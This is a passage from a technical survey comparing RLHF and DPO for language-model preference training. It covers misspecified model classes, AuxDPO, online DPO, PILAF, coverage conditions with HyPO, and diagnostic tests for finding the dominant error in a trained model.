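A simpler remedy, having raters compare independent pairs drawn from the reference policy $\mu$, may often achieve much the same. If rewards also differ little enough for the sigmoid to be nearly linear, DPO minimises the squared error of reward differences over those pairs, which is twice the variance of the reward error under $\mu$. Minimising this variance gives exactly the regression formula for $\theta_{\mathrm{RLHF}}$. With the balanced counts, which a uniform reference policy would produce, and the rewards halved, DPO converges to $\beta\theta=-0.24$, compared with $-0.25$ from the formula. Gopalan and colleagues also assume in their general setup that pairs come from the reference policy, but the unbalanced example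 departs from this. The failure they demonstrate is therefore mainly a risk for datasets whose pairs come from other sources, such as several different models.

### AuxDPO on language models

In a language model the number of possible responses is far too large for one offset each. The practical version gives an offset only to the $2n$ responses in the dataset and replaces the exact condition with a penalty. Its loss is

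$$-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log\sigma\big(\Delta\hat r_i+\delta_i^w-\delta_i^l\big)+\lambda\left\|\frac1{2n}\sum_{i=1}^n\big(\delta_i^w s_i^w+\delta_i^l s_i^l\big)\right\|^2,$$

where $\Delta\hat r_i$ is the difference between the implicit rewards of the preferred and the rejected response, and the penalty weight $\lambda$ is a setting that the developer chooses.

Gopalan and colleagues fine-tuned three models with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters and tested them on RewardBench v2, a set of prompts with good and bad responses, and MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option multiple-choice questions. In one setting, they trained on 80% of the benchmark and tested on the rest. In the other, they trained on UltraFeedback, a general collection of preference data, and tested on the benchmark. The table gives the percentage of MMLU-Pro questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly. Before preference training,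 it answered 25.37% correctly.

| Method | Trained on UltraFeedback | Trained on MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 27.06 | 46.60 |
| IPO | 31.73 | 47.17 |
| DPOP | 32.64 | 48.25 |
| AuxDPO | 39.26 | 51.95 |

AuxDPO has a larger advantage when the training data come from a different source. In that setting, DPO made the model worse in several subjects. In law, DPO lowered accuracy from 27.25% to 23.61%, while AuxDPO raised it to 34.50%.

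A second measure is accuracy, which is how often the model gives the better response a higher probability than the worse one. AuxDPO improved accuracy more than DPO did in all twelve combinations of model, benchmark and training data. The largest difference was for Llama 3.2 1B on RewardBench v2 after training on UltraFeedback, where AuxDPO raised accuracy by 43.27% relative to the starting model and DPO raised it by 14.11%. IPO did better than AuxDPO in at least one case, the same model on MMLU-Pro after training on UltraFeedback.

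If misspecification explains these results, AuxDPO should help most when the policy class is small. Gopalan and colleagues tested this by training 25%, 50% or 75% of the network's layers, only the last layer, or only a low-rank adapter (a few extra weights added to that layer). They report that AuxDPO does significantly better than DPO when they train only the last layer or the adapter, which fits the explanation.

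It is less clear that the offsets work as the theory describes. The exact condition requires a weighted sum of $2n$ gradient vectors to be zero. Each vector has as many entries as the model has trainable weights, and the paper notes that this number is typically much larger than $n$. The vectors will therefore normally be linearly independent, so only all-zero offsets satisfy the condition, which turns AuxDPO back into DPO. For large models, the implementation applies the penalty to one small batch at a time and adds a term that rewards large offsets to keep them from vanishing. The offsets in these experiments therefore probably violate the condition to some extent. Part of the improvement could come from something else, such as offsets that absorb the effect of mislabelled comparisons.

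The experiments also leave out two-stage RLHF, although AuxDPO is meant to approximate its solution. AuxDPO outperformed DPO and two of its variants, but the experiments don't measure how much of the gap to RLHF remains. It also used more memory with the 8-billion-parameter model, about 82 GiB on most of the eight processors, compared with 29 GiB for DPO.

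## Which method has the smaller gap in which case

With unlimited comparisons and exact optimisation, estimation error disappears, and which method has the smaller gap depends on the model classes and on which pairs the raters compare. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* compares RLHF and DPO in four cases, according to whether the reward class contains the true reward $r^*$ and whether the policy class contains the regularised optimal policy $\pi^*$. The paper scores a policy by its regularised value $\mathcal V$, so the shortfall from $\pi^*$ is the regularised gap $\mathcal G$. It assumes that raters compare pairs of responses from the reference policy $\mu$.

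### The four cases in one example

Most of the paper's proofs use a bandit, a decision problem with a single choice and no later states. Here the choice is among three responses to one prompt. Two good responses, $g_1$ and $g_2$, have true reward 1, and a bad response, $b$, has true reward 0. The features of $b$ lie exactly halfway between those of $g_1$ and $g_2$. The reference policy is uniform, and $\beta=0.1$.

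If the policy can be any distribution, the best one gives each good response almost 50% and has a regularised value of 0.959. A log-linear policy cannot do this because the midpoint features force its probabilities to satisfy $\pi(b)^2=\pi(g_1)\,\pi(g_2)$. It can make the bad response unlikely only by making one of the good ones unlikely too. The best log-linear policy almost always produces the same good response and has a value of 0.890. It earns nearly the full true reward, and the 0.069 difference is $\beta\log 2$, the extra KL penalty for using one response instead of two. The uniform policy has a value of 0.667.

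A linear reward has a similar limitation, because it must give $b$ the average of the other two rewards. With balanced comparisons, the fitted reward is constant, as it was for the three summaries.

| Reward class | Policy class | RLHF | DPO | Proposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| contains $r^*$ | any distribution | 0.959 | 0.959 | 1 |
| contains $r^*$ | log-linear | 0.890 | 0.667 | 3 |
| linear | any distribution | 0.667 | 0.959 | 5 |
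| linear | log-linear | 0.667 | 0.667 | 6 |

(The bandit comes from the paper. The values in the table do not; they follow by direct calculation.)

In the first row, RLHF recovers $r^*$ and then finds $\pi^*$, while DPO finds $\pi^*$ directly because its implicit reward reproduces every preference probability.

When only the policy class is too small, RLHF is never worse than DPO. RLHF still recovers $r^*$, and stage two then picks the policy with the highest regularised value in the class. DPO chooses from the same class, so it cannot do better. In the bandit, RLHF gives up one good response to avoid the bad one. DPO fits the win rates of all three pairs, and raters prefer $g_1$ to $g_2$ half the time. Favouring $g_1$ would fit that pair badly and would also rank $g_2$ below $b$. DPO therefore returns the uniform policy at every temperature, however large the reward difference is.

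When only the reward class is too small, the order reverses. Stage one of RLHF has already lost the distinction between good and bad responses, and stage two cannot recover it. DPO still finds $\pi^*$. (As Theorem 6.2 already showed for log-linear policies, this requires policy features that contain something the reward features lack.)

It is not obvious which of these two cases is more common in language models. According to the paper, a policy is likely to be misspecified more often than a reward model of the same size, because the policy also has to encode the value function $v^*$. But developers often use a reward model much smaller than the policy, which favours DPO.

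### Why equal classes give equal policies

In the last row of the table, neither class contains its target, and the methods tie. Proposition 6 proves this tie under the assumption that the reward class is exactly the set of implicit rewards that the available policies can represent, where rewards that differ only by a constant for each prompt count as the same.

RLHF's first stage and DPO then find the same reward $\hat r$, as they did with shared linear features. The DPO policy has $\hat r$ as its implicit reward, so it maximises $\hat r$ minus the KL penalty over all distributions. The policy class contains this policy, so RLHF's second stage returns it too.

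The argument does not use $r^*$, so it also holds for a finite dataset, for pairs from any source, and for preferences that violate the Bradley-Terry model. It requires exact optimisation, the same comparisons and temperature for both methods, and a loss with a single minimiser. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) proves a version without a reference policy, in which an entropy bonus replaces the KL penalty.

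This result can be used to check general claims about RLHF and DPO. If a theorem's assumptions allow equal classes, and it gives one method an error that the other avoids, that difference cannot be real when the classes are equal. The constant $2\epsilon_{\mathrm{app}}$ that Nika and colleagues add for RLHF fails this check, because with equal classes any smaller bound that holds for DPO also holds for RLHF.

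### Why a larger class can give a worse policy

Propositions 8 and 9 show that when both classes are too small and one contains the other, either method can have the smaller gap, regardless of which class is larger.

Proposition 8 covers the case where the policies can represent more rewards than the reward class contains. To make DPO win, the paper combines linear rewards with a policy class that contains every distribution except $\pi^*$. RLHF stays at 0.667, and DPO can come as close to 0.959 as it likes. (The example is artificial, since DPO then has no exact best fit, only better and better ones.)

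The paper makes RLHF win by using log-linear policies and a reward class with one member, which gives $g_1$, $g_2$ and $b$ the rewards 0.1, −0.1 and 0. This reward is wrong about $g_2$ and fits the comparisons worse than a constant reward. But it favours $g_1$, which happens to be a good response, so RLHF reaches 0.729, while DPO returns the uniform policy with 0.667.

Proposition 9 covers the opposite case, where the reward class is larger. The paper adds one nonlinear reward, with values 2, 2 and 0, to the linear ones. This reward exaggerates the difference between good and bad responses but fits the comparisons better than any linear reward. RLHF then reaches 0.890 and DPO stays at 0.667.

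To show the reverse order, the paper restricts the policies to those that make $g_1$ at least $e^{20}$ times as likely as $g_2$. Because its reward is exaggerated, RLHF moves further from the reference policy than it should. This proves the proposition, but the difference in value is only about 0.000005.

A small change to the bandit makes the difference much larger. The features stay the same, and the true rewards are 1 for $g_1$, 0.5 for $g_2$ and 0 for $b$. The reward class contains all linear rewards and one nonlinear reward, which gives the responses 0.6, 0.7 and 0. With balanced comparisons, RLHF selects the nonlinear reward because its average loss per comparison is 0.658, compared with 0.679 for the best linear reward. But the nonlinear reward ranks $g_2$ first, so with log-linear policies RLHF produces $g_2$ almost every time and has a regularised value of 0.39. With the same policies,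 DPO can represent only the linear rewards. It ranks $g_1$ first and has a regularised value of 0.84.

Maximum likelihood adds up the errors over all compared pairs, but at a low temperature the policy's value depends mostly on which response is ranked first. A larger class always fits the comparisons at least as well, but it can gain accuracy on unimportant pairs while ranking the wrong response first. The paper's conclusion that the method with the better learned reward produces the better policy therefore holds only if rewards are judged by the policies they lead to rather than by their likelihood.

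### What fresh comparisons change

Everything so far assumes a fixed source of pairs. Online DPO instead draws pairs from the current policy, has raters compare them, updates the policy and repeats. When the model class is too small to contain the true reward, the best fit depends on which pairs are compared, so online DPO can end up with a different policy than DPO with a fixed source, even though the loss has the same form.

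In the bandit with linear rewards and log-linear policies, RLHF and ordinary DPO both stay at a value of 0.667. The uniform policy is also a fixed point of online DPO, since the comparisons are balanced there, but it is unstable. If random variation in the data leads to a policy that gives $g_1$ 51%, $g_2$ 19% and $b$ 31%, pairs of $g_1$ and $b$ are then 2.7 times as frequent as pairs of $g_2$ and $b$, so the next update favours $g_1$ even more. The policy keeps moving until it produces $g_1$ almost every time, with a value of 0.890. If the initial variation is towards $g_2$ instead, the policy ends at $g_2$ with the same value.

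Online DPO does as well as any log-linear policy can. It therefore beats both RLHF and ordinary DPO when the classes are equal, and it matches RLHF with a correct reward model.

Proposition 7 proves that online DPO can have a smaller gap than both RLHF and ordinary DPO. Its example uses true rewards of 24, 12 and 0, with $\beta=1$ and a limit on how far the policy can move. Online DPO has a value of about 20.3, compared with about 15.6 for RLHF and ordinary DPO.

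The comparison is uneven, though, because online DPO gets new labels and RLHF does not. Online DPO's advantage comes from those labels, not from leaving out the reward model. If a developer refits the reward model to the same new pairs and reruns stage two, the equal-class argument applies to each round, and RLHF returns the same policy as DPO refitted to those pairs.

The policy can also fail to improve even with fresh comparisons. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, a policy that almost never produced the best response received almost no comparisons that could correct it. Proposition 7 shows only that online DPO can have the smaller gap.

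### Sampling pairs to match the value of the policy

As noted for reward models, maximum likelihood gives too little weight to errors on pairs with very different rewards. DPO has the same problem, even when its pairs come from the current policy.

Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *PILAF*, compensate by choosing those pairs more often. Let $\hat r=\beta\log(\pi/\mu)$ be the implicit reward of the current policy $\pi$. Their sampler uses two modified policies,

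$$\pi^+\propto\pi\,e^{\hat r},\qquad \pi^-\propto\pi\,e^{-\hat r}.$$

The first leans towards responses that the current policy already favours over the reference policy, and the second leans away from them. Some of the time the sampler draws both responses from $\pi$. Otherwise it draws one from $\pi^+$ and one from $\pi^-$. With the right mixing probability, and ignoring the order within a pair, the chance of choosing $y$ and $y'$ is proportional to

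$$\frac{\pi(y)\,\pi(y')}{\sigma'\big(\hat r(y)-\hat r(y')\big)}.$$

To see why this helps, write $\Delta r^*$ and $\Delta\hat r$ for the true and implicit reward differences within a pair. Each pair contributes to the DPO gradient in proportion to

$$\sigma(\Delta r^*)-\sigma(\Delta\hat r)\approx\sigma'(\Delta\hat r)\,(\Delta r^*-\Delta\hat r).$$

The slope $\sigma'$ cancels against the sampling probability, which leaves the error in the reward difference, on which the regularised value depends. Theorem 4.1 of Feng and colleagues states the result: a step that lowers the DPO loss also raises the regularised value, up to an error that is second order in $\Delta r^*-\Delta\hat r$. (The theorem also needs a weight for each prompt.)

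That error is harmless when the implicit reward is nearly right, but it never goes away when the class is too small. Proposition 4 of *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* uses this to show that PILAF cannot always close the gap to RLHF. The bandit now has rewards of 12, 12 and 0, with $\beta=1$, and the policies may make one good response at most $e^4$ times as likely as the other. RLHF with a correct reward reaches a value of about 9.9, while ordinary DPO and online DPO with PILAF both return the uniform policy, whose value is 8.

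This bandit differs from the earlier one in the size of its rewards. At the uniform policy, the approximation above treats a win probability $p$ as a reward difference of $4(p-\tfrac12)$. It therefore turns a true difference of 1 into 0.92, which is nearly right, but turns a true difference of 12 into about 2, because no response can win more than 100% of the time.

A short calculation, not in the paper, shows when this matters. Let $R$ be the true reward of the two good responses. Near the uniform policy, favouring one of them raises the regularised value if $\beta<R/3$. Online DPO moves in that direction only if

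$$\beta<\tfrac43\big(\sigma(R)-\tfrac12\big).$$

For $R=1$ the two thresholds are 0.33 and 0.31, so they give different results only in a narrow range of temperatures. For $R=12$ they are 4 and 0.67, and the paper's choice of $\beta=1$ lies between them. PILAF has the same threshold as plain online sampling because the two methods are nearly the same close to the reference policy. This trap is therefore a minor concern in the bandit if true rewards lie between 0 and 1, as Nika and colleagues assume, but it becomes serious when raters agree almost unanimously.

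For language models, Feng and colleagues simplify the sampler. They draw both responses from the current policy half the time, and build $\pi^+$ and $\pi^-$ one token at a time by mixing the scores of the current and reference models. Generating each pair takes about 1.5 times as much compute as plain sampling, but the method needs no extra labels.

The PILAF experiment used Llama-3.1-8B at $\beta=0.1$, with another reward model in place of human raters. With new comparisons collected in large rounds, PILAF gave an average reward of −9.80 and a KL divergence of 25.0, while plain sampling gave −10.16 and 35.2. PILAF also reached the baselines' final reward in about 40% less training time. These results support the sampler, but the experiment compares only versions of DPO, so it doesn't show whether PILAF closes the gap to RLHF.

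### Coverage and the KL penalty

RLHF measures the KL penalty on responses that the current policy generates, while DPO uses only the responses in the dataset. DPO therefore doesn't directly check how far the policy moves from the reference policy on other responses.

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, use this difference to derive separate coverage conditions for the two methods. They consider pairs from the reference policy $\mu$ and look at the ratio $\pi(y\mid x)/\mu(y\mid x)$. Global coverage means that this ratio is at most $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ for every policy and every response. Local coverage requires a bound $C_{\mathrm{loc}}$ only for policies within a given KL divergence of $\mu$. If the learned reward has a mean squared error of $\varepsilon$ on responses from $\mu$, their bounds are

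$$\mathcal G_{\mathrm{DPO}}=O\big(C_{\mathrm{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\big),\qquad \mathcal G_{\mathrm{RLHF}}=O\big(C_{\mathrm{loc}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\big).$$

The constant for RLHF is never larger than the constant for DPO, and it can be much smaller.

Without global coverage, DPO can fail completely. Suppose $\mu$ produces only two of three possible responses, and the implicit reward is too low by 0.01 on both. At $\beta=0.1$, each then has only $e^{-0.1}$, or about 90%, of its optimal probability. The remaining 10% goes to the third response, which $\mu$ never produces, so the KL penalty is infinite. This error doesn't increase the DPO loss, because the loss depends only on the ratio of the two compared responses' probabilities, which is exactly right.

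A language model gives every response some probability, so its penalty stays finite. But if a policy can put all its probability on any single response, $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ must be at least one divided by the language model's probability for its least likely response. For long texts, this lower bound is extremely large.

RLHF has the weaker requirement only because Song and colleagues assume that its learned rewards are bounded. If these rewards lie between $-R'$ and $R'$, the KL divergence of the RLHF policy from $\mu$ is at most $2R'/\beta$. Song and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF could fail in the same way if the reward model gave the third response an arbitrarily high score. They also show that DPO gets the same guarantee as RLHF if its class excludes every policy whose KL divergence from $\mu$ exceeds $2R'/\beta$.

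The coverage theorems are consistent with the equal-class result because they compare different classes, a bounded set of rewards and an unbounded one. This difference reflects common practice, since developers often clip or normalise a reward model's scores.

The bound also allows the RLHF policy to differ greatly from $\mu$. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\beta=0.1$, the policy can make a response up to $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as likely as $\mu$ does.

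Excluding policies by their KL divergence is impractical for a large model, so Song and colleagues add a KL penalty to DPO in a method called HyPO. It trains on the same preference comparisons as DPO and estimates the KL divergence from newly sampled responses, which need no labels. On a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from DPO's 44.4% to 50.5% and lowered the KL divergence from 69 to 49. Its win rates were still below those published for PPO.

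Good coverage doesn't remove approximation error. The bandit has global coverage, as did the example of Gopalan and colleagues, but DPO with log-linear policies still gets only 0.667. HyPO would not help there, because the uniform policy already has zero KL divergence. In the bounds, a class that is too small leaves an $\varepsilon$ that does not go to zero, and coverage only limits how much that error can grow.

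### A claim about corrupted preferences

In the doctoral thesis *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo (2026) claims that RLHF has a general advantage over DPO when preferences deviate from the Bradley-Terry model. Let $\gamma$ be the largest difference between the actual preference probabilities and those of the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model. Theorem 3.7 gives DPO a gap of at least order $\gamma$ and RLHF a gap of at most order $\gamma^2$, assuming that the reward class contains a function within order $\gamma^2$ of $r^*$.

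As in Theorem 6.1, the problem is that maximum likelihood need not select that function. In the thesis's argument for DPO, a coin flip in effect replaces a fraction $\gamma$ of the judgments. With $\gamma=0.1$ and a true reward difference of 1, the better response wins 70.8% of the time instead of 73.1%. An unrestricted reward model and DPO both learn the reward difference that fits this rate, 0.885, even though both classes contain the true difference. With $\gamma=0.05$ the error is 0.058, about half the error of 0.115 at $\gamma=0.1$, so the reward error is first order in $\gamma$ for both methods.

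With unrestricted classes, the assumption holds and, by the equal-class result, RLHF and DPO return the same policy. The two rates then conflict, because when $\gamma$ is small that policy's gap cannot be both at least of order $\gamma$ and at most of order $\gamma^2$. For the regularised gap, the bound $\varepsilon^2/(2\beta)$ from the section on reward models gives the quadratic rate for both methods.

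Guo also reports simulations in which RLHF does better, with an expected reward of 0.886 against 0.824 for DPO at $\gamma=0.1$ and the widest reward model. The theorem's argument does not explain that difference, which may come from unequal classes or from the training procedure. The claim is therefore not a reason to prefer RLHF when labels are noisy.

### Choosing between the methods

For a developer who has to choose, these results suggest the following steps.

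1. Compare the rewards that the reward model can represent with the implicit rewards of the policy class. If they are the same, and both methods will use the same comparisons, choose by computing cost and by how easily $\beta$ can be tuned.
2. If the reward model is adequate but the policy class is too small, use RLHF.
3. If the policy class is adequate but the reward model is too small, use DPO, or enlarge the reward model and return to step 1.
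4. If both are too small and they differ, train both and let raters compare the resulting policies. A better fit to held-out comparisons does not settle the question.
5. If the trained policy produces responses unlike those in the dataset, collect new comparisons for whichever method is in use. Take most pairs from the current policy and some from other sources.
6. When using DPO, measure the KL divergence on generated responses. If it is far above what a bounded reward would allow, add a penalty such as the one in HyPO.

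## Finding the dominant error in a trained language model

Those steps assume that a developer knows which model class is too small, which is rarely obvious with a trained language model. Nobody knows the true reward $r^*$ or the regularised optimal policy $\pi^*$, so nobody can compute the sub-optimality gap or its parts. But the developer has raters' choices, each model's predictions of those choices, and samples from the policies. Five tests use these to narrow down the cause of a shortfall.

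### What raters' choices reveal

Start with how well a model predicts preferences. Ask two raters to judge each held-out pair independently. Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be 1 if the rater prefers the first response and 0 otherwise. If $p$ is the true probability that the first response wins and $q$ is the model's prediction, then

$$\mathbb E\big[(z_1-q)(z_2-q)\big]=(p-q)^2,$$

because the two raters' deviations from $p$ are independent. The average of this product over many pairs therefore estimates the mean squared error in win probability, although $p$ is unknown for every single pair. (This estimator and the small numerical examples below do not come from the papers.) Near even odds, an error of 0.05 in win probability corresponds to an error of 0.2 in the reward difference.

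With 10,000 pairs, the estimate's standard error is about 0.002, which is small enough to detect a typical error of 0.07 in win probability but not one of 0.02. The judgments of each pair must come from different people, because someone who remembers their first judgment will repeat it, and the formula then counts rater noise as model error. Comparing two models requires only one judgment per pair, because most of the noise affects both models equally and cancels.

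A win rate is the natural way to compare two policies. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a policy that wins 55% of comparisons has an average true reward about 0.2 higher than its opponent's. The win rate measures only the difference between the two policies, but any policy that beats the trained one gives a lower bound on the sub-optimality gap. The developer can easily build such a policy by letting raters pick the best of several samples.

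### Adding comparisons

The easiest test is to train on an eighth, half and all of the data, and plot the held-out error. The part of the error that falls as the data grows is estimation error. The rest is approximation error or the result of incomplete training, and it also includes regularisation bias if the error is measured in the policy's reward instead of its predictions.

A plateau in the error is easy to miss, or to see where there is none. Suppose the mean squared error in win probability is 0.015 with 5,000 comparisons and 0.011 with 10,000. The error will level off at 0.007 if estimation error falls like $1/n$, but at 0.001 if it falls like $1/\sqrt n$. A third run with 2,500 comparisons hardly helps to distinguish the two rates, since they predict errors of 0.023 and 0.021. The dataset sizes have to be far apart. They should also be random subsets of one dataset, because adding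 comparisons from another source changes the limiting fit.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* applies a version of this test to the difference between the two methods. The experiments use Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters and about 93,000 human comparisons of summaries of forum posts. DPO trains one policy directly on the comparisons. For the other, the researchers first fit a reward model to the same comparisons, starting from the same checkpoint. They then sample 25 summaries per prompt, rank them with the reward model, and train on the best and worst with the DPO loss. This is a two-stage method like RLHF, but the second stage uses only the ranking, not the size of the scores. Both policies use the same optimiser and number of gradient steps, and neither gets new human labels.

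The two-stage policy had a win rate 10 to 12 points higher, with GPT-4o as the judge on 600 prompts and a sampling error of about 2 points. The difference stayed roughly constant when the researchers trained on smaller and smaller fractions of the data. If the difference came only from estimation error, it should narrow with more data, because both methods' estimation errors shrink. Either the difference has another cause, or 93,000 comparisons are too few for the narrowing to show.

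The finding is harder to explain given the equal-class result, which implies no difference at any sample size. Either the classes differ in this experiment or the optimisation is inexact. The reward model replaces the layer that produces token probabilities with a single linear output, which may change the class. The second stage optimises the RLHF objective only approximately. The reward model was also trained with ten times DPO's learning rate and half its batch size, so it took twice as many steps per pass through the data.

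A smaller experiment shows the pattern that estimation error would produce. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* fine-tunes GPT-2-large, with 774 million parameters, on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset in which people judged which of two responses was better and which was safer. An explicit reward model and DPO are trained from the same checkpoint and with the same settings, using three random seeds. The explicit reward model outperforms DPO's implicit reward as the number of comparisons falls, for both kinds of judgment.

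The paper presents this result as confirmation of its theorem on sparse rewards. The result is consistent with the theorem, but the experiment neither varies nor measures sparsity. Using identical settings for both methods also does not make the comparison neutral. DPO worked significantly better with a low learning rate on the summarisation task, but the GPT-2 experiment used a much higher rate for both methods, $10^{-4}$, which the researchers had not tuned extensively. All the models reached at least 85% accuracy on their training data, so a failure to fit that data does not explain the result.

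### Enlarging one model at a time

If the error has levelled off, the developer can try a larger reward model while keeping the policy fixed, then a larger policy while keeping the reward model fixed. If the larger reward model lowers the plateau, the reward class was too small. DPO has no separate reward model, so the developer can enlarge only the policy.

A larger pretrained model has more capacity, but it usually also has better features from pretraining and so needs fewer comparisons. A single run at one sample size cannot separate the effect of capacity from that of better features. Developers can separate them by comparing whole learning curves, or by freezing some layers of one network, which restricts the class and leaves the pretraining unchanged. However the developer changes the class, raters should judge the resulting policy as well as the predictions, because a larger reward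 class can fit the comparisons better and still rank the wrong response first.

In the summarisation experiments, the size of the reward model had little effect on its quality, as measured by best-of-$N$ sampling, which draws $N$ responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Reward models much smaller than the policy did nearly as well as those the same size as it, and much larger ones did no better. The reward class was therefore probably not the bottleneck for ranking these summaries. *Understanding the Performance Gap* cites this line of work for the stronger view that a policy needs more capacity than a reward model, but the finding that a small reward model is enough doesn't establish how large the policy must be.

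The same paper also tests the four combinations of adequate and inadequate classes on GPT-2-large. A published reward model for harmlessness serves as the true reward, so $r^*$ is known. The researchers weaken the policy class by freezing the first half of the policy's blocks, and they weaken the reward model by training only its last block and output layer.

| Reward model | Policy | Which method does better |
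|---|---|---|
| The true reward itself | All layers trained | RLHF, increasingly as the reward scale grows |
| The true reward itself | First half frozen | RLHF |
| Trained, mostly frozen | All layers trained | DPO |
| Trained, mostly frozen | First half frozen | DPO |

The ordering matches the theory in the second and third rows. The theory allows either result in the last row, where the paper attributes DPO's lead to a reward model that was too weak.

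The labels in the table need care. "DPO" here is online DPO: it trains on pairs from the current policy, and for each pair it receives the exact win probability under the true reward. "RLHF" does not use PPO. It fits the differences in implicit reward to the differences in the given reward, again on pairs from the current policy, by minimising

$$\mathbb E_{y,y'\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\big(\Delta r-\Delta\hat r_\theta\big)^2\Big].$$

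In the second row, both methods learn from the true reward on fresh samples and differ only in the loss, so this is a clean comparison of a squared loss with a logistic one. In the last two rows, their training data also differ. The reward model gets 9,000 stored comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF, apparently with that dataset's own safety labels, which may not agree with the model used as the true reward. DPO gets exact feedback from that model on new responses to 10,000 prompts. A fully trainable reward model might therefore have lost too. Isolating the effect of the reward class would require labeling the stored pairs with the true reward and comparing a frozen reward model with an unfrozen one.

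Freezing half the blocks also does not prove that $\pi^*$ lies outside the policy class, since hundreds of millions of weights remain trainable. If the true reward is known, this is easy to check by training on it with the squared loss above. The loss reaches zero only at $\pi^*$, where the implicit reward equals the true reward up to a constant for each prompt. If the loss stalls well above zero, however long training runs and whichever optimiser it uses, the remaining loss measures approximation error.

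### Changing which responses raters compare

When the model class doesn't contain the true reward $r^*$, even the model learned from unlimited data depends on which pairs raters compare. A developer can therefore detect misspecification without knowing $r^*$ by fitting the same model to two sets of pairs and checking whether the results differ by more than chance would explain.

In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, the fitted slope was 0.88 when raters compared all pairs equally often and 0.18 when 98% of the comparisons were between A and B. With 10,000 comparisons in each set, the difference of 0.70 is about six standard errors, so the test would easily detect the misfit. A language model's individual weights mean little, so the developer can instead compare the two models' predicted win probabilities on a common set of pairs. The developer then checks whether those predictions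 differ by more than the predictions of models trained on different random halves of a single source.

A significant difference has other possible causes. One set of raters may have stricter standards than the other, so the same people should label both. One source may also cover a direction that the other barely contains, so the fit to the other source is poor there even if the class is adequate. Or the preferences may follow no reward at all, which the log-odds test on triples of responses can check. In that case, a larger reward model won't help. A small difference is weak evidence too, because two sources can distort the fit in the same direction.

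*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* changes the source of pairs for a different reason. The human comparisons came from many different policies, and perhaps only an explicit reward model could use such varied data. To test this, the researchers built a narrower dataset in which the starting policy generated both summaries in each pair and GPT-4o labelled them. A second stage that began from the starting policy now did about as well as offline DPO, but one that began from the DPO policy still improved on that policy. Variety in the data therefore doesn't explain why the reward model is useful. The experiment doesn't test for misspecification, because it replaced the human raters and the responses at the same time.

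The researchers also nearly tripled the number of prompts in the second stage, with the reward model supplying the labels, but the win rate barely rose. Developers can use the same check on their own second stage. If more generated samples don't help, a shortage of them is not the dominant error.

### Ranking with the explicit and the implicit reward

A reward model scores responses explicitly and a DPO policy scores them implicitly, so the developer can compare how well the two rewards predict raters' choices. Accuracy on held-out pairs from the original source measures how well each reward fits the data. Accuracy on pairs newly sampled from the trained policies measures whether that fit extends to the responses the policies produce. If both rewards do well on the old pairs and badly on the new ones, the likely problem is poor coverage. If the explicit reward does well on both sets and the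 implicit one doesn't, DPO's fit is at fault. If the explicit reward does well on both sets but the RLHF policy is still poor, the loss probably arises in stage two.

The new pairs should come from both policies. A DPO policy produces responses that its implicit reward scores highly, including those it overrates, so pairs drawn only from that policy make the implicit reward look worse than it is. Pairs drawn only from the RLHF policy do the same to the explicit reward. Accuracy can also mislead because it counts every pair equally, but at a low temperature the policy's value depends mostly on the highest-ranked responses.

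On the summarisation data, the explicit reward had the best likelihood on held-out comparisons, followed by an implicit reward without a reference policy and then the ordinary DPO reward. Best-of-$N$ selection gave the same order once $N$ was large, whether the samples came from the starting policy or the DPO policy. The DPO-trained rewards used the lower learning rate and larger batches, so some of this difference may again come from training settings.

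Explicit and implicit rewards can rank responses differently even when they start from the same network and learn from the same dataset. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, attribute this to how each reward depends on individual tokens. An explicit reward is a linear function of the network's hidden representation of the whole response, a list of numbers that tends to encode meaning. A training step that raises one response's score therefore also raises the scores of responses with similar representations. The implicit reward is a sum of log-probabilities of particular tokens. Because the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to one, making the chosen wording more likely can make a paraphrase less likely.

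The simplest case shows the mechanism exactly. Let each response be a single token, and train only the matrix $U$ that turns the prompt's representation $h_x$ into token scores. The DPO loss depends on $U$ only through

$$\big(U_{y^w}-U_{y^l}\big)^\top h_x,$$

because the normalising constant cancels. Training therefore changes only the rows of $U$ that belong to tokens in the dataset. For two tokens that never appeared there, the difference in implicit reward stays exactly zero, and the accuracy stays at 50% however long training lasts. An explicit reward model can rank the same two tokens correctly if their representations resemble those of the training responses.

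This failure comes from what the training data leave undetermined, though a developer could easily mistake it for approximation error. The model class is large enough for a single prompt, because a free choice of $U$ can represent any ranking of the tokens as long as $h_x$ is not zero. Adding comparisons that include the missing tokens would fix the failure.

With longer responses, the implicit reward can do worse than chance. Razin and colleagues wrote four responses that agree with a statement and four that disagree, and trained four small language models to prefer agreement. The explicit and implicit rewards both ranked the original responses perfectly, even on new prompts. On paraphrased responses, the explicit reward stayed 100% accurate, but the implicit reward's accuracy fell to about 2%, which means it almost always preferred the disagreeing ones. A held-out set that reuses the training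 phrases would not have revealed this failure, so the new pairs in this test should include rewordings.

In more realistic experiments, Razin and colleagues trained six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback or on RewardMATH, a set of mathematical solutions, with three seeds each. They then tested the models on reworded responses or on a different domain. For the general chat data, they reworded responses by paraphrasing them or translating them into French or Spanish. The explicit reward was more accurate on ordinary held-out chat data and more robust to new wording, but the implicit reward did as well or better when the test moved from chat to mathematics or code. The results therefore don't support a general claim that implicit rewards extrapolate worse. The researchers found the same pattern for a third design, in which the reward is the probability that the network answers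 "Yes" when asked whether a response is good, so the linear output layer is not essential to the explicit reward's advantage.

### Changing the temperature

In RLHF, the developer can keep the fitted reward and rerun only stage two at several values of $\beta$. If raters prefer the policies with lower $\beta$, regularisation bias from the KL penalty was a large part of the loss. If lowering $\beta$ raises the reward model's score but raters like the responses less, the reward model is wrong about the responses that the policy has moved towards. If lowering $\beta$ does not raise the score, stage two has not converged.

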